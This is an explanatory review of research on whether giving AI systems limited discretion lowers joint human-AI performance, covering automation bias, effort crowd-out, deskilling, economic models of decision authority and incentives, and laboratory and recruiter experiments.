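# Whether giving an AI system limited discretion can make outcomes worse

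## What limited discretion means and what to compare it with

Organisations can hand decisions to computers in two broad ways. They can write a fixed rule that gives the same output whenever stated conditions hold, or they can give a system limited discretion, which means letting it weigh each case and choose within set bounds while a person stays responsible for the outcome. Limited discretion is appealing because rules handle unusual cases badly. But when a system seems to judge well, the people around it may check it less, put less effort into the cases left to them, or use it to do things they would not do themselves. If their behaviour changes enough, the final decisions can be worse than under a fixed rule, even though the system itself is good.

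Exam marking is an everyday case. Unlike multiple-choice questions, written answers require someone to decide how much a half-right explanation is worth, and a language model can now do that. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science two exercises with 41 student answers each, which OpenAI's o4-mini model had already marked from a grading scheme. The organisers explained that university regulations required a human check. The experts had 20 minutes, or about fifteen seconds an answer. They often went through the answers one at a time anyway, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred approaches such as looking for answers the model had marked too generously or concentrating on borderline ones. The study was meant to guide the design of an interface and did not test accuracy, so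 it remains open whether students get fairer marks this way than from a teacher alone, from a program that counts keywords, or from the model with nobody checking.

### Who holds the discretion

The keyword program applies a fixed rule. It adds one point for each word on the list, whatever the rest of the case. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) draw on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin to contrast rules with judgment. A rule either applies or doesn't, while principles have weight and someone has to balance them. In their example, a person tells a chatbot about being tired and having trouble concentrating. Being accurate, referring the person to a doctor and avoiding needless worry are all reasonable aims, but they favour different replies, and none of them determines which should take priority.

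Limited discretion, or partial judgment, is the authority to do that balancing within bounds while a person remains responsible. Under selective automation, for example, the system decides the cases in which it is confident and passes the rest to people. Under partial driving automation, which the engineering body SAE International classes as Level 2, a car steers and controls its speed while the driver must supervise throughout. Full automation removes the person once someone has set the task, but it doesn't necessarily involve more discretion. A car-park barrier, for instance, follows a fixed rule with nobody watching. How much discretion a system has and how closely a person supervises it are separate choices. If an organisation changes both at once and outcomes get worse, it will have trouble telling which change was responsible.

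In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains why a designer might prefer rules or judgment. Clear rules are predictable and transparent, make violations easy to spot, and are hard to manipulate. But they don't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly does harm where they no longer serve their purpose. Anthropic generally favours judgment, and sees the best case for rules where errors are very harmful, where judgment may not be robust, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. These considerations are sensible, but they concern the quality of the system's decisions and how easily others can check them. A further harm arises if the people who are supposed to check the decisions stop doing so properly.

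In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce a system's risks, in which people monitor its operation and intervene when necessary. The least demanding version is handover, where a person takes control once the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder because the person must notice a bad output that looks like all the others. The most demanding version is synergy, where person and system together do better than either alone. Gaube and colleagues also warn against arrangements that give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. This matters now that laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems, because naming a responsible person on a form may not provide any oversight.

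When the person departs from what the system recommends or does, that is an override, and the freedom to override is discretion too, only it belongs to someone else. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, study it in homelessness services, where a default rule gives a scarce place to the neediest household and a caseworker may give it instead to the one that would gain more. In their model the caseworker has a limited stock of overrides. With $\tau$ periods and $k$ overrides left, the best policy is to spend one only if the gain is at least

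$$V(\tau-1,k) - V(\tau-1,k-1),$$

where $V$ is the total welfare the caseworker can expect from that point on. The difference is what the override would be worth if saved. With two periods to go and a single override, it equals the average gain to be had in the last period. Records from St. Louis showed override rates peaking on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, though the three researchers grant that staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern. All of this is informative about how people use latitude. The default has none, so the study cannot show what happens when a machine gets some.

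In most court studies, a judge sees a risk score, which is a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court, and then decides. The score is only advice, so the judge holds the discretion. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026), a theoretical model of how to make decisions when others may supply information strategically, also uses "discretion" to mean the human share of a decision, on a scale from 0 (all human) to 1 (full commitment to an algorithm). It argues that keeping some human discretion helps to draw out informative reports, which the algorithm can then act on. This is an argument for leaving some judgment with humans rather than for giving machines more.

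### The possible comparators

A comparator is the arrangement against which a study measures the system. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019) distinguishes four degrees of involvement: the human alone, the human leading with AI help, the AI leading with human help, and the AI alone. That scale is useful, but it leaves out fixed rules, which are a necessary comparator for this question. The alternatives for exam marking are shown below.

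| Arrangement | In exam marking | What limited discretion shows against it |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | A teacher marks everything | Whether the system helps the teacher |
| Fixed rule | A program counts keywords; a teacher takes any answers the rule does not cover | Whether machine judgment beats no machine judgment |
| Limited discretion under supervision | A model awards points; a teacher checks and can change them | How much the bounds and the checking matter, if two versions differ in these |
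| Full automation | The model's marks stand | Whether the teacher's supervision adds anything |

The outcome to compare is joint performance, the quality of the final marks that the person and the system produce together. In the same experiment, it can be better than one comparator and worse than another. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. However, the combination did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone.

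Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks with the same design, in both of which the AI system alone was 73% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the system, which was 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the system alone. In classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the system, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer, which would explain both results. The hypothesis is reasonable and fits their wider finding that combining people with AI improved results when people were better at the task than the AI, and worsened them when the AI was better.

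Newer systems show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that combining people with AI gave a gain of 0.53 over people alone. In the 171 results that also had a score for the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. So a vendor can truthfully report that staff do better with its product, even when the product would do better without them.

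Neither figure compares rules with discretion. Both meta-analyses compare people working with AI to people alone and AI alone, and the 2026 one excludes experiments in which the machine was a rule-based decision aid. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 set, the person made the final choice after seeing the machine's input, so the discretion was again the person's. Only 3 experiments in that set divided the work between person and machine in advance. Their average effect was slightly positive, at 0.22, but the margin of error includes a substantial loss. In the 2026 data, dividing the work is associated with better results, but this is an exploratory correlation across very different studies.

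The machine's accuracy also doesn't determine how well a person and a machine perform together. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) proves that the best system for a person to delegate to can be a better teammate than the best system working alone, by an arbitrarily large margin. This is because people choose what to hand over based on the features they can see, and cases that look identical to them may differ in ways that matter. A system built for the cases people hand over can therefore outperform one built for all cases.

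### Why people might do worse beside a good system

Of the possible causes of worse outcomes, misplaced trust has been studied the longest. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking for oneself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people both miss problems that a system fails to flag and act on its bad advice. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has seemed reliable. A marker with automation bias might look at a doubtful score and accept it, whereas a complacent marker would no longer be checking. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice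 does not overcome it. Much of this research concerns conventional automation, so misplaced trust is not unique to systems with discretion. It counts against discretion only if it is worse there than under a rule. It may well be, because a supervisor can learn where a rule fails, while the errors of a system that weighs each case are harder to predict.

Moral licensing is a more speculative candidate. It means behaving less morally after an act that seems to establish one's good character. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who volunteers all day and then drops litter. The good act may matter because it improves the person's self-image or because it improves their reputation with onlookers, and the evidence favours reputation. With AI, a manager who has installed a careful, well-audited system might feel entitled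 to be less careful elsewhere. The nearest established idea is vicarious licensing, in which people draw on the good deeds of their own group, as *Licensing via Credentials* recounts, but software does not fit easily into the role of a group member. Plausible deniability is much more closely connected to discretion. It means being able to obtain a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. Someone who writes a fixed rule has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who sets a goal can leave the method to the machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) directly compared these two ways of instructing a machine, which few other studies have done, and found far less honesty when people set goals.

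Oversight can also change because people adjust sensibly to their circumstances. Effort crowd-out is the fall in a person's own effort when a system is likely to supply the answer. Earlier experiments cited in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) found that people tried less hard when the AI's predictions were confident, and economists have modelled how this can lower the joint result. A marker who is short of time may be right to skim, even though the students may be worse off. Deskilling is slower. *AI as Teammate* (2026) describes it as the atrophy, through disuse, of a skill the person once had, and notes that each separate act of delegation may be reasonable. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified the problem in 1983. *HAIF* (2026) summarises her point: a more reliable system leaves its operator less practised, and so less able to step in when it fails. Switching the system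 off for an afternoon would help to separate the two effects, because effort can return at once but lost skill cannot.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, an office has 1,000 cases to decide. A fixed rule decides the 900 routine cases and gets 9 wrong, and a person decides the 100 hard cases and gets 10 wrong, for 19 errors in all. The office then lets an AI system that is as accurate as the person, 90%, decide 80 of the hard cases, and it gets 8 wrong. If the person gets more than 2 of the remaining 20 wrong, the office makes more errors than before.

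| Who decides | Errors by rule | Errors by system | Errors by person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 900, person 100 | 9 | – | 10 | 19 |
| Rule 900, system 80, person 20 (still 90% accurate) | 9 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Rule 900, system 80, person 20 (out of practice, 70% accurate) | 9 | 8 | 6 | 23 |
| Rule 900, system 100 | 9 | 10 | – | 19 |
| Rule 1,000, a coin toss on the hard 100 | 59 | – | – | 59 |

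The system performs identically in the second and third rows, so the 4 extra errors come entirely from the change in the person. Those 23 errors are more than the original arrangement or full automation of the hard cases would produce, but fewer than would result from applying a rule to cases it was never meant for.

A better system could make up the difference. If $s$ is its accuracy and $p$ the person's, the total is

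$$9 + 80(1-s) + 20(1-p).$$

With $p$ at 70%, the total returns to 19 only when $s$ reaches 95%, so the system must halve its errors to offset the person's lost practice. The person could also bring the total back to 19 by reviewing the system's 80 decisions and catching 4 of its 8 mistakes, but complacency and effort crowd-out could undermine that review.

The sum assumes that the hundred hard cases are equally hard, but a selective system would not leave the person a random 20. Suppose the person had always made 4 errors on the 80 cases that the system takes and 6 on the 20 that it leaves, for the same total of 10. When the system takes its 80 cases and makes 8 errors on them, the overall total is again 23 and the person's accuracy is again 70%. This time the person has not changed, but the office has given the easier cases to a system that handles them less well. Anyone who measured only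 the person's accuracy after the change would see deskilling in both offices. Telling the two offices apart requires a record of the person's earlier accuracy on the same kind of case.

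## Formal models of how a more capable system can lower the joint result

The invented office example assumed that the person became less accurate. Economists have built models of effort crowd-out in which incentives cause this decline, even though the worker is neither careless nor confused.

The basic idea predates modern AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss and a subordinate who both look for a good project. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about the options will approve whatever a well-informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has the real authority. A boss who investigates more regains control, but the subordinate then has less reason to investigate because the boss is more likely to overrule the proposal. *The Allocation of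 Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) replaces the boss's own investigation with an AI system.

### Effort under AI authority and human authority

In one of their examples, an employer has an AI system that finds the best candidate for the firm with probability $E$, at no extra cost. A hiring manager also searches and succeeds with probability $e$. The manager chooses $e$ and bears its cost $g(e)$, which rises more and more steeply as $e$ increases.

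The employer and the manager may prefer different people. The employer's favourite is worth $B$ to the employer and $\beta b$ to the manager. The manager's favourite is worth $b$ to the manager and $\alpha B$ to the employer. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 means that one side values the other's favourite as much as its own. Leaving the post empty is worth 0 to each side, which is still better than hiring blindly.

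The employer first decides who has the final say. Under AI authority, the firm hires the AI's candidate if there is one and otherwise the manager's, so the payoffs to the employer ($u_P$) and the manager ($u_H$) are

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)e\alpha B, \qquad u_H = E\beta b + (1-E)eb - g(e).$$

Under human authority the order is reversed:

$$u_P = e\alpha B + (1-e)EB, \qquad u_H = eb + (1-e)E\beta b - g(e).$$

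The manager raises $e$ until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. With AI authority, the manager's search matters only when the AI has found nobody, which happens with probability $1-E$. With human authority it always matters, but the manager gives up the AI's candidate, worth $\beta b$, whenever there was one. The two conditions are therefore

$$(1-E)b = g'(e) \quad \text{(AI authority)}, \qquad (1-\beta E)b = g'(e) \quad \text{(human authority)}.$$

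In both, a higher $E$ shrinks the left-hand side, so effort falls as the AI improves. It falls more slowly under human authority unless $\beta = 1$, when the two are identical.

### How far the employer's payoff falls

Suppose that effort costs $e^2/2$ and that $b = 1$. Under AI authority the manager then chooses $e = 1-E$, and the employer receives

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)^2\alpha B.$$

| AI's success rate $E$ | Manager's effort $e$ | Employer's payoff, $\alpha = 1$ | Employer's payoff, $\alpha = 0.8$ | Manager's payoff, $\beta = 1$ |
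|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00B | 0.80B | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.81B | 0.70B | 0.53 |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.77B | 0.69B | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75B | 0.70B | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.81B | 0.80B | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00B | 1.00B | 1.00 |

When $\alpha = 1$, an AI that succeeds half the time lowers the employer's payoff by a quarter. The AI finds the candidate in half of the searches, and the manager, who now makes half the effort, does so in only half of the rest. The payoff returns to its level without AI only if the AI is perfect. When $\alpha = 0.8$, the payoff is lowest at $E = 1 - 1/(2\alpha) = 0.375$ and returns to its level without AI at $E = 2 - 1/\alpha = 0.75$, so an employer who could buy only a system with a 60% success rate would do better without one.

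The manager gains throughout. At $E = 0.5$, getting a good candidate less often lowers the manager's payoff by 0.25, but reduced effort raises it by 0.375, a net gain of 0.125. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the employer loses $0.25B$, so the two lose overall only if $B$ is greater than 0.5. A fall in output is therefore not always a loss to society, although this sum leaves out job applicants and others outside the firm.

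Giving the manager the final say can reduce the fall in the employer's payoff. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, an AI with $E = 0.375$ leaves the employer with $0.72B$ if the manager has authority and $0.69B$ if the AI does. The AI should have authority only once $E$ exceeds two-thirds. Athey and colleagues conclude that the AI should always decide under this cost function, but their formula inverts the ratio of the two effort levels.

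### What a fixed rule would do instead

Athey and colleagues do not include a fixed rule, but their example can be extended by supposing that a rule fills half of the posts and everyone knows in advance which half. The manager can ignore those posts. On the others, a successful search always counts, so effort stays at 1. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the employer receives $0.5B + 0.5 \times 0.8B = 0.9B$. With an AI that succeeds just as often, but on posts nobody can predict, the employer receives $0.7B$.

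So the harm arises because the manager must choose how hard to work before knowing whether the AI will succeed. This is an argument against discretion only to the extent that discretion makes a system unpredictable. Selective automation would do as well as the rule if the system passed the right cases to the manager beforehand. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, makes the similar point that oversight is cheaper when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

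### When the dip disappears

A slightly better AI helps in the cases the manager would have missed, and hurts through lost effort in the cases the AI still misses. Athey and colleagues prove that the employer always prefers the better AI under AI authority if $\alpha$ is low enough, or if

$$\frac{g'(e)}{g''(e)(1-e)} \le 1,$$

which means that effort responds weakly to incentives compared with how much room the manager leaves for improvement. In the worked example, the dip vanishes once $\alpha$ is 0.5 or less. A manager whose choices are worth so little to the employer is no great loss.

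The example also generously assumes that the manager finds the right person every time when working alone. If $b$ is 0.6, so that the manager alone succeeds 60% of the time, and $\alpha = 1$, the employer's payoff falls only from $0.60B$ to a low of $0.58B$, and it is back to $0.60B$ once the AI succeeds in a third of cases. If the manager alone would succeed half the time or less, the payoff doesn't fall at all. The loss also depends on how steeply the cost of effort rises. If effort costs $e^5/5$ and $b$ is 1 again, an AI with $E = 0.5$ reduces effort only to 0.84, and the employer gets $0.92B$ instead of $0.75B$.

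Effort can even go up under monitoring, which Aghion and Tirole contrast with their model. In monitoring, both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, as with tax evasion, and more checking makes people behave better. An AI that audits expense claims is closer to monitoring than to the hiring case, because it inspects the employee's work and does not offer a substitute for it.

From these conditions Athey and colleagues derive four types of AI:

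| Who has the final say | The employer gains from a better AI | The employer gains from a worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| Human | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

Replacement AI is good enough to make the human unnecessary. Augmentation AI helps a well-aligned human whose effort barely changes. An employer might choose unreliable AI, which is less accurate than it could be, to keep people working. With antagonistic AI, the employer biases the system towards options the human dislikes, so that the human works harder to avoid them. *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes managers who prefer to hire people like themselves. An unbiased system might provoke them into reading every application to make a case for their favourite. The firm would get more effort from the managers, but if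 they still made the decisions, the biased hiring it wanted to end would continue.

Deliberately making a system worse looks like a poor remedy when the employer could change the managers' pay instead. The model covers only who decides and how good the AI is, not changes to pay.

### Mistakes that lower the result without any shirking

Employer and worker want different things in that model, at least because only the worker bears the burden of effort. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who has fixed hours and wants to complete as many projects as possible. Each project takes some time to set up. The AI then attempts it and fails with probability $q$. The worker reviews the result for time $t$, which lowers the failure probability to $q\exp(-t)$. A worker who knows $q$ never completes fewer projects with a better AI, because time saved on one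 project goes into another.

Qi and Wang prove that a large enough overestimate of the AI always produces a range of AI capability in which the pair does worse than the human alone. Underestimating it only slows the gains from greater capability. Suppose a worker has 100 hours and each project takes one hour to set up. Working alone, the worker does best by starting about 47 projects, of which 32 succeed. With an AI that succeeds 20% of the time, a worker who knows this rate reviews each project for about 50 minutes, and 36 out of 55 succeed. A worker who thinks the AI succeeds half the time skips the review and starts 100 projects, of which 20 succeed.

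Qi and Wang give reasons to expect such mistakes to last even as people gain experience. Performance varies from task to task, new models arrive within months, and people often learn whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice. The first two reasons apply less to a fixed rule, whose conditions people can read.

Someone who spares no effort and knows exactly how accurate the AI is can still go wrong. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), the problem is evidence that person and AI share. A doctor and a system may both rely on the same X-ray, for example. If the doctor treats the system's agreement as independent confirmation, the X-ray counts twice. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and let $\tau_A$, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_0$ be the precision of the AI's signal, the person's signal and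 general background knowledge. The model's formulas imply that the AI makes the person's estimates worse when

$$\tau_A < (2\lambda - 1)(\tau_H + \tau_0).$$

If the person already knows three-quarters of the AI's evidence, the AI does harm when it is less than half as precise as the person's own informed judgment. If the overlap is half or less, the AI never does harm. Seeing the AI's signal would never hurt a person who allowed for the overlap correctly. Paying for more effort would not fix a failure to allow for it, but showing people what evidence the AI had used might.

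### Paying people to check

Where effort is the problem, pay is an obvious remedy. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start with a person who can accept an AI's answer or work one out. Let $P_A$ and $P_H$ be the chances that the AI and the person are right, $c$ the cost of working it out, and $s$ the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. The person accepts the AI's answer whenever

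$$P_A \ge P_H - \frac{c}{s}.$$

If $c/s$ is 0.1, someone who would be right 85% of the time accepts the answer of a system that is right 76% of the time. A bonus of $c/P_H$ for each correct independent answer removes the incentive to accept the less accurate answer.

Holstein and colleagues tested this on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with AI advice. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. Another earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus a 6p bonus only on images where the AI had low confidence. People in the first group took 51% of their answers straight from the AI, compared with 13% in the second group and 20% in the third.

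Improving the joint result was much harder than changing how much people relied on the AI. Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. These differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is normally too small to detect with groups of 60. Their statistical significance in the paper depends on how it weights the participants. Some people gamed the flat bonus by choosing to solve an image and then entering the AI's answer. The targeted bonus did raise accuracy from 50% to 57% on images that people classify better than the AI. But it also slowed people down, from 25 images to 24, so they probably got slightly fewer right in total.

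Paying a human checker for accuracy also becomes less effective as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a checker whose effort $e$ equals the chance of catching an AI error and, in the simplest case, costs the checker $e^2/2$. Effort changes the result only when the AI errs, which happens with probability $p$. To keep effort at 0.8, the employer must pay $0.8/p$ for each correct answer, which is 8 units when the AI errs 10% of the time and 80 when it errs 1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that any scheme based on accuracy alone eventually becomes unaffordable as the AI improves. Bastani and Cachon reached a similar result for a narrower set of contracts. As the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative explains, a rational firm may then prefer a less reliable AI, or drop the human check and accept occasional failures.

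Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors. If a tenth of tasks contain a deliberate AI mistake and each catch earns the worker 8 units, effort stays at 0.8 for an average cost of 0.64 per task, however rare the real mistakes are. In simulations with assumed worker behaviour, their full method cut the budget needed for data labelling by 70% to 80%. This is more attractive than unreliable AI because nobody has to degrade the AI's ordinary work. However, the planted errors must resemble real ones, and in a hospital someone would have to withdraw each missed one before it reached a patient. The proof also assumes that pay cannot be negative, so the model leaves out the incentive that professionals have to check when they could be dismissed or sued over a missed error.

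### When applicants can game a fixed rule

In the models so far, the weak point is the human inside the organisation. But an outsider with an interest in the decision, such as an insurance applicant, often supplies the facts of a case. *Adversarial Elicitation* gives a reason not to rely completely on a rule in such cases.

In the model, an applicant knows their own type and sends a report, which does not itself affect their payoff. Applicants of every type want the same thing, such as a low premium. The insurer announces a rule that turns reports into premiums and follows it with probability $\chi$. Otherwise it chooses the premium freely, taking into account what the report reveals. Several patterns of reporting may be stable, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. The measure of each arrangement is its guarantee, the insurer's lowest payoff across these patterns.

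A rule that always binds ($\chi = 1$) guarantees the insurer no more than it would get by ignoring reports. Since all applicants want the same outcome, the rule can draw out honest reports only by making every report equally attractive. Applicants are then indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so they may report at random, and the rule will act on the noise. Pure discretion ($\chi = 0$) guarantees no more, because if reports are meaningless, the insurer ignores them and applicants have no reason to make them meaningful.

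A mixture can do better. Suppose there are two types, low and high, and decisions run from 0 to 1, with every applicant wanting a higher number. The rule gives 0 to anyone who reports "low" and 1 to anyone who reports "high", and it applies half the time. Otherwise a free decision-maker chooses $a(\text{low})$ or $a(\text{high})$, giving more to applicants who seem likelier to be the high type. Applicants will use both reports only if they pay equally well:

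$$\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12\, a(\text{low}) = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12\, a(\text{high}).$$

The only solution is $a(\text{low}) = 1$ and $a(\text{high}) = 0$, so high types must report "low" and low types must report "high". The reports are reversed but fully informative, so the free decision-maker can correctly infer the type from them.

The rule has to get these cases wrong to obtain the information. The resulting loss shrinks as the rule makes more of the decisions, because its responses to the two reports can then differ less. The best guarantee comes from asking one yes-or-no question and using the rule almost always, but not always. In an insurance example with three types of applicant, the insurer gets about 0.21 without reports and can guarantee 0.23 with partial discretion. Full commitment could bring 0.27, but only if applicants cooperate.

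The protection is incomplete because no mixture of rule and discretion can prevent every applicant from sending the same report, a case the model excludes. It also depends on applicants working out a rather convoluted equilibrium. The argument is therefore strongest where applicants are experienced and already give varied answers, as lobbyists or large borrowers might.

The paper assigns the free decisions to a human, but its equations apply to any decision-maker that infers what a report reveals and acts in the insurer's interest. An AI system could fill that role if applicants expected it to read their reports this way. Giving it discretion could then make applicants' reports more informative but make the employees who supervise it less attentive. Which effect matters more depends on whether the useful information comes from the applicant or from the employee's own search.

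### How large the effect might be

The models show that a better system can lower the joint result even when everyone behaves sensibly, and under what conditions, but they don't show how much is lost in practice. With $\alpha = 1$ and an AI that succeeds half the time, the employer lost 25% under one cost curve and 8% under another, and would have gained with a less capable manager. Neither curve is based on observations of people at work. Estimating the loss in a real workplace would require knowing how good people are alone and how far their effort falls as the system becomes more reliable, which experiments with recruiters and fact-checkers have begun to test.

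## Laboratory experiments on attention and trust

Psychologists measured how people work with imperfect computers long before economists modelled it, and much of their early work used flight simulators. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students who flew with and without a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students, half of them with the aid, steered with a joystick while watching for 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and pressed a button for each. The aid worked properly on 88 events, failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on 6. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate.

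When the aid stayed silent, the students who had it missed 41% of the events, compared with 3% for those without it. When it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it 65% of the time. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported these percentages as a warning about cockpit design. Over all 100 events, however, students with the aid made 88.7 correct responses and those without it made 83.7. The abstract of the 1999 paper concludes that people without the aid did better, but this was true only on the events where the aid failed. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, it would stop helping if it failed on about a fifth of events. This count gives a missed engine fire the same weight as a missed radio call.

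The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it really announced 94%. But those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. People can apparently doubt a system and still leave the checking to it. Aviation Today describes similar behavior by professional pilots on simulated flights. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, then said on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

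Skitka reports a second experiment, with 144 students, in which obvious remedies did little. Adding a second crew member or displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference, and ordering students to verify had no clear effect. Explaining the two types of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6, but they still missed as many of the events that the aid failed to announce.

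### Routine performance and recovery from failure

*Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) found the same trade-off in an air traffic control task. People who had the aid were more accurate than those without it when the aid was right, but made more errors when it was wrong.

In 2014, researchers pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system with a low degree might only gather or analyse information, while one with a high degree also chooses an action and carries it out. More automation was associated with better routine performance (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) but worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). With more automation, people also tended to report a lower workload (−0.24) and to be less aware of what was going on (−0.29).

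The trade-off looked sharpest in six experiments that compared systems that analyse information with systems that choose what to do. The correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The recovery figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it matches the average of just two experiments, the only ones of the six that seem to have measured it. These six experiments are the closest the older research comes to the question of discretion, but a system can choose actions by following a fixed rule, without using judgment. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they consider essentially unpredictable.

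### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that earlier reviews dealt with traditional computer aids and that there is less research on workplaces with modern AI. One of the best-known experiments on such workplaces is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 résumés each for a software job that required strong mathematics. The résumés used data from people who had taken an international skills test, so he could check each decision against a real mathematics score. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

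Some recruiters worked without AI. Dell'Acqua accurately told the others that their AI was right in about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of cases. They practised on 12 résumés with feedback, 8 of them with the AI's advice, and the results came from the remaining 32.

| AI support | Accuracy of the AI alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Recommendations followed | Time per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
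| None | – | 72.3% | – | 20 seconds |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| Stronger AI | 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Near-perfect AI | Over 99% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that the better AI made recruiters less accurate because they "fell asleep at the wheel". *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, an article from the HBS AI Institute, where he works, calls the results "clear and striking". The difference in time is clear, but the difference in accuracy is one percentage point. A gap at least that large would appear about half the time if the two AIs had the same effect.

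Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, interprets the same results very differently. Recruiters with the weaker AI did no better than that AI alone, and those with the stronger AI lowered its accuracy from 85% to 74%. He thinks the firm should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive. Recruiters with the stronger AI still did slightly better than those with no AI (74.4% against 72.3%), contrary to a popular account he quotes from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says they did worse.

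The figures on how often recruiters followed the AI support Collins. With the stronger AI, recruiters departed from about 26 of every 100 recommendations and made about 11 fewer correct decisions than the AI alone. That implies they corrected about 8 of its 15 mistakes but overturned about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. So they lost more by overruling the AI when it was right than by failing to correct it when it was wrong. The same calculation for the weaker AI implies that recruiters corrected 24 of its 25 mistakes and overturned 23 correct recommendations. Catching 24 of 25 mistakes looks too good for people who were 72% accurate on their own, so these figures are rough at best.

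#### Doubts about the measure and the wording

Dell'Acqua's stronger evidence comes from another measure, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence. A recruiter who was right and extremely confident scored 10, one who was right but not at all confident scored 6, and one who was wrong and extremely confident scored 1. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored 0.21 points higher on this scale, with a p-value of 0.06, or 0.05 after further statistical controls. But one extra correct decision in a hundred can account for at most 0.09 of those points, so the rest must come from the recruiters' confidence. Confidence matters if a firm uses it to rank candidates, but most people wouldn't call a change in confidence alone an improvement in hiring decisions.

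Collins understood that the study's advance plan had highlighted the confidence measure, but he couldn't check because the plan was under embargo. Dell'Acqua writes that he had registered both measures.

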